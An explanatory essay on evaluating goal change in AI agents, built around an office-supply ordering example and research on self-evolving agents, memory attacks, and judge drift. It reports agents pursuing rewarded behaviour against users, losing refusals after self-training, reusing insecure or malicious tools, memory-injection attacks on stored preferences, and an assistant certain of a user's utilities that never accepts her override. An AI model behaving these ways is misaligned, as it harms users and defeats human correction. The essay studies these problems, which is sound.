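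Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change themselves to improve in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on programming tasks for three rounds and stored the strategies it had used. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its context, it refused only 54.4 percent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights had not changed, so the difference came from the stored strategies.

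Shao and colleagues also gave seven models memories of past cases and the feedback each received. In more than 60 percent of test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, even though this was worse for the user or the business. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. We can explain this without supposing that the models acquired a new goal. If a model already gives some weight to good feedback, memories about what earns such feedback will change the model's behaviour by giving it new information, some of which is misleading.

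Tool-making agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 created and reused tools with security flaws in more than 76 percent of cases. When they looked for tools elsewhere, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93 percent of the time. An agent with good goals and poor judgement about code would make the same mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence about goals.

A change of preference is more likely when an agent trains itself, because training changes its weights even if its context stays the same. Shao and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 that had trained on programming problems they set themselves, and a version of Llama 3.1 that had trained on planning tasks generated in a similar way. All of them had become less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the Qwen models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

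Another self-trained agent, SEAgent, operates a computer. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal information. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and stopped avoiding those websites. Carrying out harmful instructions could reflect a new preference for doing whatever the user asks. But nothing in its task gave it a reason to visit phishing websites, so it had probably become worse at recognising danger. That could also explain why it stopped refusing, and we can't tell from its safety scores which explanation is right.

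## How should an evaluator represent a change of goals in an AI system?

Suppose an AI agent orders supplies for an office, and its system prompt tells it to use the cheapest supplier. In fresh runs it does so 95 percent of the time. Once its context contains hundreds of orders and messages, it does so only 70 percent of the time. To judge whether its goal has changed, an evaluator must decide what counts as the agent, then what belongs in the state, and then which goal to compare the agent's behaviour with.

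### What counts as the agent

An agent defined as the model's weights alone has not changed during the run, but one that also includes the context, memory and tools has changed a good deal. Both definitions are valid, and the better one depends on what the office can act on. An office that clears the context every evening mostly needs to know about the weights and the system prompt. An office that lets the agent keep its notes for a year should test the weights and notes together, since together they determine the orders.

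The evaluator should include in the state anything that affects the agent's choices but is not modeled as part of the agent. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants an AI system off when she tells it to shut down and on when she tells it to keep running. One utility function can represent both preferences if the instruction is part of the context. If the data omit the instruction, the same person seems to reverse her preference, and a system that learns from the data will adopt whichever preference is more common.

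An evaluator could compare the agent's behaviour with the goal in the system prompt, with its behaviour in fresh runs, or with what the office wants now. Judged by the system prompt, 30 percent of the orders late in the run are wrong. In fresh runs, 5 percent are already wrong, so the increase is only 25 percentage points. If the office has come to care more about punctual deliveries, some of the orders that are wrong by the system prompt may be what it wants now.

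### Three models of the same record

Suppose the agent learned during the long run that the cheapest supplier often delivers late. Its context also filled with complaints from staff and a record of its own orders. We can describe its behaviour in at least three ways.

In the first model, the agent's goals are fixed and its information has changed. It always gave some weight to punctuality, and it now knows that the cheapest supplier delivers late. In the second, its goals are fixed but its utilities depend on the context, so punctuality matters more to it when the order appears alongside complaints. In the third, the agent's goals change during the run, so it has one utility function up to some point and another after it.

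All three fit the fall from 95 to 70 percent, but they make different predictions about further tests:

| Test | Fixed goals, changing information | Fixed goals, utilities that depend on context | Dated sequence of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a copy with an empty context | Back to 95% | Back to 95% | Stays at 70%, unless the dates start again with each run |
| Restart a copy with only the facts learned | 70% | 95% | Same as with an empty context |
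| Keep the facts, but replace the complaints with praise for saving money | Stays at 70% | Rises | Stays at 70% |
| Set a new task, in the same run, to which the facts are irrelevant | Same as in a fresh run | Differs if the complaints bear on the task | Differs if the new goal bears on the task |

The dated sequence is the least informative of the three, because a theorist who allows a new goal at every date can fit any record. It becomes useful when we know of an event that could have changed the goal, such as a training run or an edit to the system prompt. The second model has a similar weakness if every context can have its own utilities.

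The first two models are also hard to distinguish. A complaint is both pressure and evidence about what the staff want. If we count the whole context as information, the first model can explain everything the second can. Observing more orders in the same long run would not help much, since choices alone reveal only the products of probability and utility. The evaluator has to specify in advance which parts of the context count as information, and then vary them separately.

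Other kinds of change need other representations:

| What has changed | How to represent it |
|---|---|
| The agent has learned a relevant fact | The same utilities with new probabilities |
| The instruction has dropped out of the context | The same policy in a different state, where the state records what text the agent has |
| Messages influence the agent without telling it anything new | Utilities that depend on the context |
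| The operator has edited the assigned goal | A goal parameter in the state, or a dated sequence with a known date |
| Training has changed the weights | A separate ranking for each version of the model |
| The agent has met a possibility missing from the evaluator's list | A larger state space |
| The agent wavers between options that serve different aims | Several utility functions, with no ranking where they disagree |
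| The model that scores the agent has changed | The same agent, with the scoring model's version in the state |

### Dividing the fall between causes

Suppose the evaluator starts a fresh copy of the agent and gives it only the facts the agent learned during the long run. The copy picks the cheapest supplier 85 percent of the time. The first model predicted 70 percent and the second 95, so neither is right by itself. The simplest reading is that information accounts for 10 points of the fall (95 − 85) and the rest of the context for 15 (85 − 70).

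An evaluator can make this comparison by copying the agent and running the same weights with different contexts, whereas we could never watch Ana spend the same year in both flats. The attribution still depends on several assumptions.

One is that the list of facts is complete and contains nothing else. "The cheapest supplier was late nine times" belongs on it, but "the staff are furious about the delays" is less clear. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) faced a similar problem with *BeliefShift*, a test of how well AI systems follow users' changing opinions. To separate opinions that change because of evidence from opinions that a model nudges without any, they had annotators log the new facts in each conversation. *BeliefShift* treats evidence as verifiable for health and product choices, but not for politics or personal values. Facts are likely to be hardest to separate from pressure when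 the goal itself involves values.

The attribution also assumes that the facts have the same effect in a short context as in a long one. To check this, the evaluator could remove the facts from the long context:

| | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short context | 95% | 85% |
| Long context | Not yet tested | 70% |

If the missing figure is 80 percent, the facts cause a 10-point drop in either context and the division holds. But complaints about late deliveries may have little effect on an agent that doesn't know which supplier is late. If the missing figure is 92 percent, the rest of the context causes only a 3-point drop by itself, and adding the facts then causes a further 22-point drop. Information would then account for 10 points or 22, depending on which cause we introduce first. Averaging the two orders would give 16 points to information and 9 to the rest, but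 it wouldn't show that 12 of the 25 points appear only when both causes are present.

Which cause is larger also depends on whether the evaluator measures the change in percentage points or in utility. Under the formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to models' choices, with variances that add up to 1, choosing the cheapest supplier 95, 85 and 70 percent of the time corresponds to utility gaps of 1.64, 1.04 and 0.52 between that supplier and the alternative. Information then reduces the gap by about 0.61 and the rest of the context by about 0.51, so information is the larger cause in utility, although it accounts for only 10 percentage points and the rest of the context for 15.

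Both estimates also have sampling error. With 100 runs in each condition, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 18 points for the 10-point estimate and about 4 to 26 points for the 15-point estimate.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but they would not remove the uncertainty from runs that end without a usable order. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss such missing data in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. Suppose 20 percent of the long runs crash, and the agent picks the cheapest supplier in 70 percent of the others. If we assume nothing about the crashed runs, the true figure for all long runs could be anywhere from 0.8 × 70 = 56 percent to 56 + 20 = 76 percent. The part of the fall due to the rest of the context is then between 9 and 29 points. If we assume that the figure for the crashed runs would have been within 10 points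 of the figure for the others, the range shrinks to between 13 and 17 points. But we need a reason to believe this, and Dominitz and Manski stress that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

The evaluator still has to determine whether each part of the fall reflects a change of goal, an innocent mistake, or something else. Under the system prompt, the agent was supposed to choose the cheapest supplier, whether or not it was punctual. If facts about delays make the agent buy elsewhere, it probably cared about punctuality all along, so the 10 points suggest that its goal never quite matched the assigned one. The other 15 could come from the complaints, from a habit of repeating earlier orders, or from losing track of the instruction. The evaluator could test the last possibility by repeating the instruction at the end of the long context. If the figure rises to 85 percent, losing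 track of the instruction becomes the most likely of these explanations.

### Has the user's goal changed?

If the evaluator judges an assistant by what its user wants now, the evaluator must also know whether the user has changed her mind. Suppose an assistant has noted that its user likes detailed explanations, then reads a sentence saying that she wants short summaries. She may have changed her mind, she may want brevity only for meetings, or she may be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document that the assistant read. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies how an assistant can tell these cases apart. It addresses the user's preferences and the assistant's memory of them, not the assistant's own goals.

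They first prove a limit on simple rules. Suppose a rule considers only where a statement came from and how long ago the assistant last confirmed the belief it contradicts. Let δ measure how different genuine changes and attacks look on these two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct), when the attacker imitates genuine changes as well as possible. Then

share of attacks accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

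If δ is 0.3 and the rule accepts 20 percent of attacks, it must reject at least half of all genuine changes. Asking the user can avoid this limit, and is worthwhile if asking is little trouble and her answer is reliable.

The paper's system, of the same name, uses the whole conversation history and asks the user when it is unsure. It stores stable values, preferences tied to one setting, and goals for a single session separately, and reduces the weight of each kind at its own rate. Ignoring a learned correction, a stable value loses about 9 percent of its weight in nine days, and a session's goal loses about 99 percent.

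In 480 test conversations, attacks succeeded 11.5 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 20 percent of the time against a filter that accepts only what comes from the user. CAPTURE also followed 83.5 percent of genuine changes, while the filter followed 74.1 percent. The filter did especially badly when users pasted in text that an attacker had written, because it counted that text as the user's own.

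The way CAPTURE represents preferences seems to help when a user wants different things in different settings. It correctly limited the old preference to one setting in 71 percent of such cases, compared with 4 percent for a memory that replaces old preferences with new ones. But much of CAPTURE's resistance to attack comes from training on labelled examples. Against another model with the same labels and a simpler memory, 15.9 percent of attacks succeeded.

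When the attacker could use CAPTURE's released weights to search for better wording, attacks succeeded 24.7 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from the filter's 22.1 percent. Language models also wrote the test conversations. In a second test, which used the real histories of 40 people, the researchers added the attacks themselves, so we know little about how well the method would work against real attackers.

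### Has the judge changed?

A short program can check whether an agent used the cheapest supplier. For vaguer goals, such as being polite to suppliers, evaluators often use another language model to score the agent. If the scoring model becomes stricter between the fresh runs and the long ones, the agent's score will fall even if its behaviour stays the same.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which a change in the judge may have reversed a study's conclusion. The agent answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a standard strategy, and the agent became more likely to use strategies that won. Liu measured how much training on one kind of task changed which strategies the agent later favoured on another. On this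 measure, 0 means no effect and anything above 0.5 counts as strong.

In May 2026, the effect of text tasks on GPT-4o's later visual tasks averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, Liu repeated the procedure with what was supposed to be the same version of the model, and the effect was exactly 0 in all eight runs. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is an unannounced update to the model.

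That conclusion is too strong, because Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have changed something itself. When Liu tried a different route on 27 June, the strong effect returned, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 in two versions of the experiment. Liu calls a run by this second route a completed replication on the official service, but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody attempted one. The exact zeros are also suspicious, because they would appear if the judge's replies had been unusable and the strategies had kept their starting weights. In another part of the study, Liu excluded GPT-4o results with equal weights and zero accuracy as an artifact. The case still shows that a result from one month may not hold the next, but we don't know whether the judge changed.

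*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether the agent or the judge scoring it has changed. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of items, called anchors. The judge then rescores the anchors at regular intervals while it scores the agent's new work. If the agent gets worse, its new scores fall, but the judge's scores for the anchors should stay the same. If the judge's anchor scores move away from the human scores, the judge has changed.

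Li treats the monitoring as a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If the judge has not changed, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An evaluator who raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20 can therefore check after every item and keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5 percent. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every item gave false alarms in 75 percent of the data streams in which nothing had changed. If the judge scores several qualities, the threshold has to be higher than 20.

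When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the alarm for the agent, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. But the method is designed to attribute the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, so it would miss an agent that gets worse just as its judge changes. The evaluator should therefore rescore the agent's old and new work with one judge before concluding that the agent has not gotten worse.

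### Which explanations should the evaluator allow for?

The evaluator must eventually decide what to do. Dominitz and Manski point out that even if the options, their values and the decision rule stay the same, the chosen action "can vary markedly with the specified state space". We can see this by giving the office three options and three possible explanations, with invented values:

| | New facts explain the fall | The rest of the context explains it | The provider has replaced the model |
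|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the agent running | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear its context | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Switch to another model | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Suppose the office uses minimax regret, a rule that Savage suggested in 1951. The regret of an option in a state is how much worse it is than the best option in that state, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the office considers only the first two explanations, the largest regrets are 7 for leaving the agent running, 4 for clearing its context and 6 for switching models, so it should clear the context. Clearing is better than switching in both states, so there seems to be no reason to switch. If the office adds the third explanation, the largest regrets become 8, 7 and 6, so it should switch models.

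A state space that is too small can thus rule out a good option, while one that is too large can fail to rule out bad options because it includes possibilities that the evidence has already excluded. Dominitz and Manski recommend a "realistic" state space based on credible information, but they concede that "realistic" and "credible" are vague, and that telling people to be realistic is empty by itself.

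An advocate of expected utility could reply that minimax regret makes the choice of states matter too much. If the office gives the third explanation a probability of 0.05 and divides the rest equally between the other two, clearing the context has an expected utility of about 7.2 and switching about 4.7. Switching becomes better only if the third explanation's probability exceeds 0.3. This is a good reply when the office has some basis for the probability, such as a record of how often the provider replaces models. Without one, the office has only replaced the problem of choosing which states to list with that of choosing a probability it cannot justify.

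### When options cannot be compared

So far we have assumed that there is always a definite ranking to discover. Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe AI systems must allow for people whose preferences are incomplete. Suppose an office manager cares about both cost and punctuality but has no fixed way of trading one against the other. A cheap supplier scores 9 on cost and 3 on punctuality, and a rival scores 4 and 7. If we force her to choose, she may weight the two equally today and pick the cheap supplier, by 6 to 5.5. Tomorrow, with the same scores, she may give cost a weight of 0.4 and punctuality 0.6, and pick the rival, by 5.8 to 5.4.

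They prove that an AI assistant which assumes a single utility function will mistake such reversals for errors. If the assistant is also certain that it knows her utilities, it will never let her overrule it, because it expects that she could only make things worse. They trace the problem to how language models are usually trained on human preferences, where people must choose one of two answers and cannot say that the two are incomparable. They propose letting people say so and having the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. Leaving the decision to a rational person is then never clearly worse than the assistant's other options.

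An evaluator could also apply incomparability to an AI agent, though Benavoli and colleagues discuss only human preferences. If incomparability explains an agent's reversals, they should occur when one supplier is cheaper and the other more punctual, and disappear when one supplier is better on both. Incomparability explains wavering better than it explains a steady fall from 95 to 70 percent, which would require the weights to have moved towards punctuality. That change in weights would again need explaining.

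One drawback is that an assistant that acts only when every utility function agrees will often do nothing or ask for help. Another is that someone with incomplete preferences may swap one supplier for a rival, and then the rival for a slightly worse version of the first, so she can be open to the same kind of exploitation as someone whose tastes change.

The method has a more serious problem for our purpose: it learns the value of each act directly, without separating beliefs from tastes. An evaluator who used only these values could not tell whether new information or a new goal had changed them. Benavoli and colleagues consider learning values directly an advantage because it avoids Savage's assumption that utility does not depend on the state. They also leave open how an AI system should keep learning when the definition of a state may change over time.
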